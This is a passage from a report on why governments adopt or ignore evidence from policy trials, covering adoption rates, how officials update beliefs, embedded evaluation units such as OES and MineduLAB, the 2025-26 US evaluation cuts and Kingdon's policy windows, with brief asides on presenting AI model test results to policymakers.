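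DIV also shows why a low adoption rate may not be a problem. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, estimated that five of the projects, including road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses and cheap reading glasses, produced benefits worth $281 million, while the whole portfolio cost $16 million. Kremer is DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a fund that tries many ideas can indeed do very well if the best few spread. The good ideas have to be the ones that survive, though, and among new messages in the US cities they mostly weren't. Despite its strong record, DIV closed when the US government dismantled USAID. The Center for Global Development reports that a privately funded successor has since launched.

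DellaVigna and colleagues also list rates from other studies. In China, Wang and Yang (2022) found that 54% of 633 policies tried out in some regions were later rolled out nationally. But the regions were not chosen at random and local politicians put in extra effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how the national government would respond to a rigorous trial. Adoption can be low among firms too. Atkin and colleagues (2017) offered football makers in Pakistan a more efficient production method, and only 14% of the firms used it for more than 1,000 balls.

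In larger government programmes, having a routine in place may not be enough for evidence to be used. *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Rao, 2024) matched 128 evaluations of conditional cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean to later spending on the same programmes. These programmes pay poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. They already had staff, budgets and recipients, so a government could act on a good result just by spending more. Yet better results did not lead to larger increases in spending. A positive and significant result went with $1.65 million more than a null result, which is less than 1% of the average yearly change in spending. Results predicted spending only when they were available within about four years of the period they measured.

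Rao's finding suggests that an existing routine is not enough to get governments to use evidence when the decision is expensive. It does not refute the inertia explanation, because national budgets, unlike letters, result from political bargaining.

### A follow-up in the Dominican Republic

*Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats* (Agte, Morales and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the inertia explanation since 2024. The Dominican education ministry had tested four short videos that told pupils how much more people earn if they stay in school. In a trial with about 2,500 schools, the videos reduced dropout by 3 percentage points and slightly raised test scores. The ministry then put them on the compulsory school calendar for September 2018.

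By the standards of the city study, this was a success, because a government ran a trial, got a good result and adopted the policy. But when the researchers checked a control group of schools that got only the ministry's usual emails and a phone call, 37% had sent in the required photo of pupils watching the videos. In the original trial, when staff attended workshops, 83% of schools had shown the videos.

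The researchers randomly assigned 2,724 principals to different kinds of extra encouragement. Telling them about the trial's results made no difference, nor did technical help or the chance to win a tablet computer worth 16% of a month's salary. Two more reminder calls raised the share who sent a photo by 20 percentage points. When the ministry later asked the same principals to run an anti-bullying campaign, reminders raised compliance by 24 points, and telling principals that the ministry was monitoring them raised it by 4.5 points.

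This counts against the version of the inertia explanation in which the main obstacle is the work of setting something up for the first time. If that were right, schools that had shown the videos during the trial should have found it easier to show them again. But they were no more likely to comply than the other schools, and the comparison is fair because the original trial had assigned schools at random. The same reasoning applies to the US cities, which had already written and sent every new message once. The obstacle to sending them again must have been something that recurs each time, such as the staff hours or the need for somebody to remember.

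Agte and colleagues suggest that a temporary trial does not last long enough to create a routine. This is plausible but hard to test, because any failure to continue can be taken as proof that no routine had formed. Their results more directly support another explanation, limited attention. Principals without a secretary were less likely to show the videos, and those with more demands on their time responded more strongly to reminders.

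The US officials had rated reminders as one of the least useful kinds of help. They may have misjudged what would help them, or their task may be too different from the principals' to compare. The principals had an order to do one specific thing in a particular week, while no one had told the city staff to keep sending a message indefinitely. A phone call can prompt people to do a job they have accepted, but it may not lead them to treat an optional task as part of their job.

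### What would count against inertia

A simple check would be to ask cities before each trial whether they plan to keep the message if it works. If most of the new messages were planned as one-offs, the gap in adoption between new and existing messages would reflect the cities' plans rather than inertia. DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the cities years later, too late to find this out reliably.

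Researchers could also give some departments a few paid hours of staff time to keep using a successful message. A large rise in adoption would suggest that the problem was a shortage of staff time, which a city can fix with money. If staff didn't use the hours, or spent them on other work, the better explanation would be that the message was a low priority.

The most direct way to test whether inertia is the main obstacle would be to make adoption the default. A city could choose some new messages at random and agree in advance that the successful ones will keep going out unless an official cancels them. If inertia is the main obstacle, most of these messages should stay in use. If officials cancelled most of them, they must have objected to the messages themselves, and the 12% adoption rate would look much more like a considered decision.

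## How officials revise their views when shown results

An office may drop a successful policy out of inertia, or because nobody there believed the result. DellaVigna and colleagues could only infer city officials' beliefs from the officials' later actions. Other researchers have asked officials what they expect a policy to achieve, shown them a study, and then asked again. Judging the answers requires a standard for how far a result should change someone's mind.

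### The updating rule

The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which DellaVigna and colleagues used to model the cities' decisions. It averages the official's prior estimate and the study's result, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. This assumes that both uncertainties follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Suppose an official's best guess is that a job-training scheme has no effect on employment, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A study then estimates that the scheme raises employment by 10 points. If the study's standard error is 5 points, it is as precise as the official's prior estimate, so the revised estimate is 5 points, halfway between the two. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the study is four times as precise as the prior, and the revised estimate is 8 points.

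| Standard error of the study | Weight on the study | Revised estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many participants, so a large study should change minds much more than a small one. Good and bad news should change minds equally. If the study had found a 10-point fall in employment, the official's estimate should have dropped to −5 or −8.

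An official may barely react to a study without being biased. Suppose an official expects a program to have no effect, and a study with a standard error of 2.5 finds an effect of 10 points. If the official's prior has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, Bayes' rule raises the estimate only to 1.4. The official may also doubt that a result from elsewhere applies locally. If the true effects in the two places typically differ by 5 points, the official should add 5² to the study's squared standard error. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the study then gets a weight of only 0.44, and the revised estimate is 4.4. To show that officials depart from Bayes' rule, researchers therefore need to know how sure the officials were beforehand and how relevant they thought the study was.

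### How much weight officials give a study

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, held during conference breaks, 764 local officials and politicians, about half of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then offered each of them the result of a real trial, picked at random from four, and told them only its location and number of participants.

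To measure how much participants valued the result, the researchers gave each of them 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them bid some of the tickets to see the result. The average bid was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% of participants bid something. This is some evidence that officials want research, although they may spend lottery tickets more freely than a municipal budget. Most participants received the result whatever they bid, so the researchers could also see how the less interested ones reacted.

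On average, participants gave the study about one third of the weight and their own prior about two thirds. The first study they saw got a weight of about 0.37, and the second got 0.26. The rule requires some decline, because an official who has already seen one study has less to learn from the next. Someone who gives the first study a weight of 0.37 should give a second, equally precise study a weight of 0.27.

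Individual officials' revisions varied widely around the average. About 28% did not change their estimate at all, 15% moved it away from the study's result, and 13% moved it past the result. Some of this is probably rounding, because the tablet accepted only coarse answers, which would have hidden small revisions. Hjort and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of their first guess, so it is impossible to tell whether a weight of one third on the study's result was too high or too low.

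Brazilian officials showed no preference for evidence from other developing countries, though the researchers had expected one. Participants bid about as much for studies from the United States as for studies from Jamaica and Colombia, and gave them similar weight. Some may have thought their municipality had more in common with the United States. None of the four studies came from Brazil, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more officials would trust a local result.

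### Neglect of uncertainty

Participants bid about 9% more for the two large studies and gave them more weight, but the difference in weight was much smaller than the rule implies. If only sample size matters, the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the prior should rise in proportion to the number of people studied. The Colombian trial studied 1,420 people and the Jamaican one 130, so the ratio should have been about 11 times as high for Colombia, but it was only 1.8 times as high. For a US national study of 4,667 people and a Michigan study of 123, the ratio should have been 38 times as high for the national study, but it was only 5.4 times as high.

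This comparison probably exaggerates the mistake. A larger sample reduces a study's chance error, but not the differences between Brazil and Colombia. In the job-training example, halving the standard error from 5 to 2.5 raises the study's weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If effects also differ by 5 points between places, the weight rises only from 0.33 to 0.44. Officials who worried mainly about whether foreign results would apply at home were right to care less about sample size.

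Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They recruited 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were development agency staff and researchers. Respondents spread probabilities over the possible effects of an invented programme on school enrolment, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. They then saw two invented results, which the researchers described as replications of the same programme. Some respondents saw narrow confidence intervals, some saw wide ones, and some saw none. (A confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.)

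Respondents reacted too little to the width of the intervals. They also gave more weight to results above their expectations than to results equally far below them. Neither finding held up in every version of the analysis. For example, better-than-expected results got 17 percentage points more weight when the researchers included some extreme answers. When they kept only people who gave the new results a weight between 0 and 1, the difference was 8 points, which could be due to chance.

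Vivalt and Coville used their estimates to simulate what a typical respondent would believe after seeing six studies of cash transfers, about the number available on a typical topic in development economics. The respondent would think the programme raised enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while someone with the same prior who followed Bayes' rule would estimate 4.1. That difference would rarely change a decision. The respondent would also be too confident, which is more serious. Their 95% range for the true effect would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Small pilots often come before large studies, so an official who is too sure after the pilots may give too little weight to the better evidence that follows.

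The government officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their predictions, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But the researchers who took part showed much the same biases when they saw new results. They probably started out more cautious because they had read more studies, rather than because they interpreted studies better.

Respondents did pay some attention to the intervals. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a sum of money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. They gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money when the results came with wide intervals, and 7.1 points more when the estimated effects were one point higher.

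A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that confidence intervals are part of the problem. The workers, who bid tokens for information, bid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval (24.0 tokens against 22.4 in one case). The two intervals contain the same information, so the bids should have been the same. When the researchers described precision by sample size instead, bids ranged from 14.6 tokens for the least precise result to 25.9 for the most precise, compared with 17.4 to 22.4 for 95% intervals. Someone following the rule would have bid from 4.9 to 39.8, so sample sizes helped, but not very much.

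An official who neglects uncertainty could easily take Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts for a firm success rate of 30%.

### Good news and bad news

Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news, but their participants gave similar weight, on average, to results above and below their priors. The comparison was rough, because the two large studies had also found the smallest effects, and the estimate for those studies alone was imprecise. Still, both teams found that officials neglect uncertainty, so the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that they favour good news.

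Officials also seem to respond to bad news. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, studied reactions to a large trial that found a widely used programme to be ineffective. Policymakers had been too optimistic about the programme, but they adjusted their views when they saw the evidence.

It is hard to predict what officials would regard as good news about an AI model. A minister who wants to attract AI companies may be relieved by a low score on a hacking test, while one who has campaigned for tighter rules may prefer a high one. Their political commitments may shape their reactions more than general optimism does.

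### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested the effect of such commitments on 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the country's total. The researchers first asked the councillors whether they preferred public or private provision of services such as child care and elderly care. Later in the survey, the councillors looked at a small table of invented figures and said which of two providers had done better.

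In one table shown to councillors, 107 parents were satisfied with the first school and 32 were dissatisfied. At the second school, 47 were satisfied and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77% at the first. A careless reader could think the first did better because it had more satisfied parents in total. Other councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance.

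When the providers had neutral names, such as "School A" and "School B", between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their political views made no clear difference. The researchers labelled the providers "public" and "private" for other councillors, chosen at random. In this group, an estimated 84% to 98% of those whose views the figures most supported answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures most contradicted.

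In a further experiment, the researchers gave councillors one, three or five comparisons of two providers of rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew with more evidence, from 28 to 50 percentage points. This was mainly because supporters' accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while opponents' changed little. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected more evidence to make the right answer harder to reject.

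If long experience suggests that public schools are better, one small table should not overturn that belief. This doesn't justify the councillors' answers, though, because they were asked which school did better according to the table, and experience doesn't change what the table shows. More data should also have reduced the influence of their priors, and it didn't.

A better objection is that the councillors had nothing to lose by being wrong. The figures were openly fictitious, and people sometimes use factual survey questions to express their opinions. A councillor choosing a real contractor might read the table more carefully, but colleagues and voters would also be watching which side they took.

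These results need not conflict with those from Brazil, where Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted evidence against their prior beliefs. An official can accept having been wrong about the effect of a nursery programme without giving up a political position, which is harder for a councillor who has spent years arguing against private schools. In a follow-up to the Danish work, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan concluded that politicians resist attempts to correct this kind of bias more than the general public does.

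### What an effect is worth

An official who reads a result correctly must still decide how much to spend on the programme. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees at 22 agencies for the highest cost at which they would support funding various invented programmes. Each description gave the number of people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. Toma and Bell varied these three features at random, so the total impact of the same programme differed by up to 1,000 times between versions.

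Respondents valued a programme with ten times the impact at only about twice as much. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that the value they placed on a programme rose by roughly 0.33% when its impact rose by 1%. An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rose in proportion to impact.

Some of this could reflect what officials want, since a programme can have political or other benefits that do not grow with the number of people it helps. To test whether the difficulty of the task also mattered, Toma and Bell tried two decision aids:

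- Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26.
- Adding a calculator that gave the yearly cost per person helped raised it by 0.20.

The calculator used only numbers that respondents already had, so it should have made no difference if their low sensitivity had come entirely from their preferences.

The side-by-side result is a little less convincing. When two descriptions differ in only one number, respondents can easily tell which number the researchers care about, and they may have reacted to that. Only 13% of the people invited completed the survey, and no real money was at stake. Even so, the comparison is a simple aid that someone presenting AI test results could copy by showing a new model's scores beside an older model's.

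When Toma and Bell asked federal employees what stopped them from using evidence, one of the most common answers was "uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action". The US city officials had instead put priority from senior decision-makers first. The federal employees were answering about evidence in general, while the city officials were answering about a specific letter and knew exactly what using the evidence would involve.

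### From a changed belief to a changed policy

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether information changed what governments did. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what trials of such letters had found, showed an example and handed out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

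Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. In the control group, 32% of respondents said their municipality used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, whether or not they attended, the increase was about 4 points. Tax officials' answers showed about the same effect as the mayors', which makes it unlikely that mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

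It is less clear that the research findings themselves caused the change. Mayors who attended the session, and their tax officials, later gave estimates of the letters' effect about 20% closer to the figure presented there. But the session also reminded mayors that such letters exist and showed them how to write one. A simple recommendation without evidence might have worked as well, and the experiment did not test one.

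The mayors were roughly as responsive as the US cities, which kept 12% of the new messages they had tested. Out of every 100 mayors who attended, about 68 would otherwise have sent no reminders, and the session led about 10 of those 68, or 15%, to start. The comparison is rough, because the Brazilian figure measures how much the information changed what mayors did, while the American one is simply the share of messages adopted. But in both countries, most governments that could have sent a useful letter did not.

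The Brazilian letter had a good chance of being adopted because it was cheap, simple and within the mayor's power. Mayors also had a reason to want it, since many local governments were short of money. An early childhood programme needs staff, buildings and a yearly budget, so a mayor convinced that it worked might still be unable to pay for it. Hjort and colleagues measured officials' beliefs about such programmes, but not whether anyone later adopted one.

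Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because the American messages were cheap too. The two groups also differed in whether they lacked information. Some Brazilian mayors learned something new and could order their tax office to act on it. The American departments had run the trials themselves and remembered the results well, so telling them again would probably have changed little. The school principals studied by Agte and colleagues fit this pattern, since they responded to reminders but not to evidence.

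Who hears a result first may therefore matter a lot. In Brazil, the researchers spoke to mayors, and the tax officials' beliefs changed as well. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026), in *How Do Organizations Learn?*, tested this at the World Bank by giving research on the effects of generative AI to either senior or junior staff. The findings spread further when senior staff received them. The researchers measured spread by whether colleagues engaged with the material and what they recalled of it, so the result doesn't show whether anyone acted on the findings.

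## Evaluation units inside government

In the experiments in Brazil and at the World Bank, researchers delivered their findings and left. Many governments have tried something more lasting, the embedded unit, which is a team of evaluators that works inside government or side by side with the officials who decide. There are four reasons to expect such a unit to get more evidence used:

- Its staff can ask officials what they need to decide, and study that.
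- They can use the government's own records and send messages through its normal channels, which makes trials cheaper and quicker.
- Officials who have worked with the same evaluators for years may trust them more, even when the news is bad.
- The evaluators are still there when a decision comes up, perhaps long after the trial ended.

The trials in US cities already had the first two advantages, yet the cities adopted only 27% of the messages. If embedding raises adoption, trust or presence is probably the main reason. An outside partner can't easily provide someone who will notice a year later that a successful reminder has stopped going out. The reminder calls to Dominican principals suggest that such a person could help, at least where officials have already accepted the task.

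### Three units and their records

The best-known unit is the Behavioural Insights Team, whose North American office ran the city trials. Halpern (2019), in *Finding the 'unicorns'*, recalls that Prime Minister David Cameron and his deputy, Nick Clegg, set it up in 10 Downing Street after the 2010 election. One of its tasks was to find alternatives to regulation. Although the team worked near the prime minister, the National Audit Office found early on that departments had not yet consulted it about such alternatives when they assessed new rules, according to Research Live's *Behavioural Insight Team yet to win converts, finds NAO*.

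In 2014 the team left government and became a company owned by the Cabinet Office, its employees and the innovation charity Nesta. By the time Nesta took full ownership, the team had grown from seven people to more than 250 and had run over 700 trials, according to Ravi Gurumurthy, Nesta's chief executive. The team is now closer to a consultancy than an embedded unit. It has published some trials in academic journals and summarised others in annual updates, but DellaVigna and colleagues still had to ask the US cities what they had adopted.

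The US Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) runs evaluations with other agencies. It is part of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and OES says this position gives it an "independent yet intragovernmental perspective". Many of its evaluators are on loan from universities and other employers, initially for a year. This brings in research skills, but a unit with high turnover may struggle to build long relationships with officials.

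GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025) explains that OES evaluators write an analysis plan in advance, which colleagues outside the project review. A second analyst then repeats the analysis from the raw data, and OES shares all findings, including negative and null ones. In its June 2026 recruitment notice, OES reports more than 100 impact evaluations with over 24 agencies but does not say how many results those agencies adopted.

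Peru's education ministry created the third unit, MineduLAB, with help from two research organisations, J-PAL and Innovations for Poverty Action. The ministry's *What is MineduLAB?* describes the unit's job as testing low-cost changes to existing programmes, and new ideas from behavioural science or educational theory. According to an article from On Think Tanks, a website about policy research, most of the ideas came from the offices that would have to carry out the changes, which gave those offices a stake in the results.

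One MineduLAB trial sent text messages to school principals about a school maintenance programme. Hernandez Agramonte's *Minedulab Innovation Lab for Education Policy* reports that the messages raised the delivery of spending reports by 4.4 percentage points in preliminary results, and that the ministry extended them to more than 20,000 schools. The messages supported a programme that was already running, much like the letters that US cities tended to keep.

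MineduLAB's overall adoption rate is hard to distinguish from that of the cities. Innovations for Poverty Action's *A Case from the Portfolio* counts nine ideas tested in the first two years, two of which were expanded nationally. J-PAL's *A government innovation lab to improve education* also counts nine trials by 2018, but says the ministry had committed to expanding three of the programmes. The adoption rate is therefore 22% or 33%. With only nine trials, even the higher figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 65%. The rate among ideas that worked could be much higher, since the ministry had no reason to expand the failures.

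Both counts come from organisations that helped to build the lab. On Think Tanks' *Beyond the Hype* (2024) warns that most writing about MineduLAB is based on the lab's original design and intentions. A commitment to expand a programme may also have little effect in schools, as the Dominican ministry found with its compulsory videos.

### A randomised test in the US Congress

Case histories like these can't show that embedding evaluators in government causes their findings to be adopted, because a government that sets up an evaluation unit is probably already more interested in evidence. A direct test would start with departments that all want evaluations, then randomly assign some a resident team and give the others the same studies from outside evaluators.

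*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that comes closer to this than any case history. During the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), the team randomly assigned congressional offices to receive or not receive a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. They also randomly assigned researchers.

Trained go-betweens first asked each office about its current priorities in child and family policy. They then searched a network of volunteer researchers for those who worked on these subjects and arranged meetings. An office working on the opioid crisis, for example, might meet researchers who study substance use. The researchers followed up with briefings, fact sheets or suggested wording for a bill, but they could not lobby for or against it. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, and about 30 researchers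 spent roughly 288 hours answering them, less than four hours per request.

Offices that received the service introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, according to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*. They did not introduce more bills overall, so they seem to have added research to bills they would have written anyway. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the value these offices said they placed on research rose by over 7%. It found no increase in tactical use, meaning the use of research as political ammunition.

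Because of the random assignment, this is good evidence that the service changed what offices wrote. It is weaker evidence that research changed any policy, because a bill can mention a study without following it and most bills never become law. The people who designed the service also ran the trial. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with state legislators, in which the team measured references to research in public statements. Legislators who received its help referred to research in over 20% more of their social media posts, but references in posts are even weaker evidence of a policy change than references in bills.

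The trial also tested only part of what an embedded unit does. The researchers stayed at their universities and worked on questions that the offices had chosen. They did not get access to government data or spend years alongside the same officials. Each office received the whole service at once, so the trial can't separate the effect of better-chosen questions from that of personal contact. The evidence on units like those in Peru and GSA is still almost entirely case histories.

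### Safe questions and unwelcome results

An embedded unit needs officials to cooperate, so it has reason to avoid questions they would dislike. Its methods can also narrow its work. The Policy & Politics blog's *Behavioural insights teams in practice* (2020) describes two studies of Australian units, one based on observing staff in the federal team and the other on interviews in that team and two state teams. Randomised trials helped the units promote their approach within government, but the focus on trials sometimes led them to leave out problems they couldn't test this way. *MineduLab, the Innovation Laboratory for a Cost-Effective Educational Policy in Peru* similarly concludes that quick, low-cost trials won over senior officials but limited the lab's capacity to innovate.

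The 2026 evaluations that OES planned for its host agency, GSA, are a good example of safe questions. GSA's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) has three topics: how to fill federal offices, how to avoid protests from companies that lose contracts, and how staff use an AI chat tool. Each matches a priority that GSA's leaders had already set. One of those priorities is to centralise federal purchasing, but none of the evaluations tests whether this saves money.

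This may be a reasonable trade-off. Carol Weiss thought that research mostly settles narrow decisions, so a unit that sticks to them may have as much direct influence as it can expect. But then somebody else has to ask whether the larger policy works. OES does not seem to ask this often within GSA. Of the 21 evaluations of GSA programmes it completed between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, 13 were descriptive and only four measured outcomes or impact.

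Strict rules on rigour and publication protect a unit's findings, but they may also put off the officials it wants to help. When GSA interviewed 13 of its own staff in spring 2025, one said that some colleagues hesitated to work with OES because they feared a new team would judge their programme. Others worried that OES's careful process would produce results too late. The rule that OES must share every finding has no effect if an office never asks for an evaluation.

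Leaders can also put pressure on evaluation units over unwelcome results. The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement* (2026), by a former leader of the evidence team in the White House budget office, says that many policy leaders don't want to know if their idea failed, and that publishing proof of waste is politically damaging. This is a motive for burying results, but the paper doesn't document a unit that did so. A unit would find such pressure hard to resist if the same leaders approved its next project.

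### What went wrong after the Evidence Act

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 was meant to spread evaluation across the US government. Under the Act, agencies appointed evaluation officers, planned evaluations each year and wrote "learning agendas", which list the questions an agency wants to answer. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for better use of government data, reported that by late 2024, 95% of large agencies had published a learning agenda and 83% of federal evaluation officials said the Act was helping them achieve their missions. The 95% figure measures compliance with the Act, and the officials' jobs depend partly on it.

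The Federation of American Scientists' article is more critical. Agencies sometimes wrote learning agendas because Congress and the budget office required them, even though nobody running a programme had asked for answers. Evaluations routinely finished after the budget decisions they could have informed. Officials who needed two pages or a conversation got a technical report. Evaluation officers often had two or three jobs, with no staff or budget of their own, and some worked far from the people who designed programmes and set spending. As a result, many agencies had evaluators who were absent when decisions came up.

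According to the article, when evidence did shape a decision, it was usually because someone with a budget and access to leadership wanted the evidence. This fits what US city officials said would help them. The article is one insider's recollection, with no comparison group, but it is more credible because the writer helped run the system and admits its mistakes.

The article also borrows a distinction from the Institutional Architecture Lab, which studies how to design public institutions. Some institutions only produce knowledge. Others produce findings that decision-makers must formally consider, and in a few, a fixed level of evidence triggers a change. The Evidence Act was meant to ensure formal consideration, but agencies often only produced knowledge.

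The US aid agency, USAID, went further than most in November 2022, when it hired the economist Dean Karlan to lead its first Office of the Chief Economist, which had more than 30 staff. In Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid*, Karlan describes the office as an internal consulting unit. Congress decided how much to spend on each sector and USAID's country offices chose the projects. Karlan could not overrule either, but proposals for awards above $100 million had to go through his office, which advised the agency's leaders on cost-effectiveness before they decided.

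By its own count, the office moved about $1.7 billion towards programmes with stronger evidence or better evaluations. Nobody knows how much of this money would have moved anyway. Karlan says the total would have been zero without staff who were already eager to use evidence, so the office may mostly have helped people who needed little persuading.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

A week after President Trump's second inauguration, USAID put Karlan and 57 other senior staff on leave. In *Why Dean Karlan, chief economist of USAID, resigned this week* (NPR, 2025), he says he offered several times to help identify the most cost-effective programmes, one of the administration's stated aims, but got no reply. He resigned in February 2025. According to *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026), the administration ended about 83% of USAID's awards and dismissed nearly all of its 10,000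 staff. Aid spending has since resumed without an aid agency, so most of the people who knew what USAID had learned are no longer there to apply it.

The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, lost about 90% of its staff in a year. The number fell from 192 to 22, according to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a report that GAO, Congress's auditor, published on 1 December 2026. Starting in February 2025, the department also ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director. According to the department's Office of Inspector General, the largest cancelled contracts were for educational studies, some of which the law appears to have required.

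The department had decided that the institute needed only 20 people, but GAO found no analysis to support that number. The institute began to rebuild in September 2025 and hired at least nine people, including at least seven whom the department had laid off. A department spokesperson replied that GAO's report ignores "the bigger picture" (Blake, 2026, *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm 'At Risk'*).

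The case for reforming the institute was respectable. A review by Amber Northern, an adviser from the right-leaning Thomas B. Fordham Institute, concluded in February 2026 that the institute's work should be leaner, more relevant and timelier (Sawchuk and Stone, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists has made similar criticisms of federal evaluation in general. But the department brought in Northern two months after the main layoffs, so her review cannot have prompted them.

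Other evaluation offices suffered. In February 2026 the health department decided to restructure the Office of Planning, Research, and Evaluation, which studies programmes for children and families and manages more than $150 million a year in grants and contracts. The Data Foundation (2026), which opposed the decision, said it would "effectively dismantle" the office. The White House budget office's evidence team no longer exists.

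OES is still running. In June 2026 it was recruiting evaluators and preparing to present work with the Social Security Administration, the tax service and the Small Business Administration, according to its bulletin *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* (2026). Its focus on efficiency may have helped it survive. It may also have helped that OES borrows many of its staff and belongs to an agency that the administration wanted to give more work. There are too few cases to tell which of these factors mattered.

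Karlan's office also worked on efficiency, and it closed along with its host agency. The layoffs at the Institute of Education Sciences went ahead despite its legal mandate, which dates from 2002. Embedded units, including AISI and CAISI, can therefore lose influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. The Behavioural Insights Team reduced this risk by leaving government, but as a result its staff are no longer in the building when officials make decisions.

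## Political timing

Embedded units and individual results can both lose their influence when a new government takes office. A finding that could have changed a decision may be useless a few months later, once the vote is over or the minister who wanted it has gone.

### Policy windows

The best-known account of political timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, divides policymaking into three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians want to do.

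A policy window is a short period when an issue has attention, a workable proposal and political support at once. Kingdon's account of these windows drew on a 1972 theory that compared organisations to garbage cans, where problems and solutions pile up independently. Organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

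A solution should be ready before the issue it addresses becomes urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a new proposal, and that most windows for policy change close unused. A trial that starts when an issue becomes urgent will therefore usually finish too late, so a proposal tested years earlier has a better chance of being adopted.

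Kingdon's account doesn't predict when a window will open or which proposal will win. It also doesn't require the winning proposal to work, since an untested idea with a determined sponsor can be as ready as a tested one. The account is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, because a researcher can conclude that the streams met if a law passed and that one was missing if it failed. To test the account, a researcher would have to judge, before knowing the outcome, whether a window was open, but most researchers who apply it don't test its hypotheses. The US action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 followed a security alarm, which fits the account, but many other sequences of events would have fitted it too.

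### Three ways to miss a decision

The simplest timing failure is a result that arrives after the decision. Congress considered President Nixon's guaranteed-income plan in 1970 and 1971, but the New Jersey experiment did not finish paying families until September 1972. Greenberg and Mandell (1990), in *Research Utilization in Policymaking*, say that analysts released the early New Jersey results only "under considerable duress". A result can also be too late well before the final vote. Carol Weiss observed that by the time congressional committees start work on a specific bill, its main ideas are usually already becoming fixed.

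A result may also arrive when the government is not considering the policy that was tested. The final report on the Seattle and Denver experiment came out in 1983, when no one was seriously promoting a negative income tax any more. This failure can be temporary, because governments sometimes return to a policy. The four experiments came too late for Nixon's plan, but all of them had produced findings in time for the debate over President Carter's similar plan.

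In the third case, the result is ready but its sponsor has left office. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term, and new presidents traditionally scrapped their predecessors' anti-poverty programmes. *Scholars Who Became Practitioners* (Lustig, 2011) gives examples from 1982 and 1994, when the old and new presidents came from the same party. A faster trial would not help if the successor wants a programme of his own.

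### Progresa and the 2000 election

Mexico's Progresa programme is the standard example of a policy that avoided this problem. It began in August 1997 and paid mothers in poor rural families if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. Santiago Levy, an economist in the finance ministry, and José Gómez de León, a demographer who became the programme's first director, led the design. Lustig, who helped arrange the evaluation while at the Inter-American Development Bank, recalls that Gómez de León saw very early that the programme would need rigorous outside evaluations to survive political attacks.

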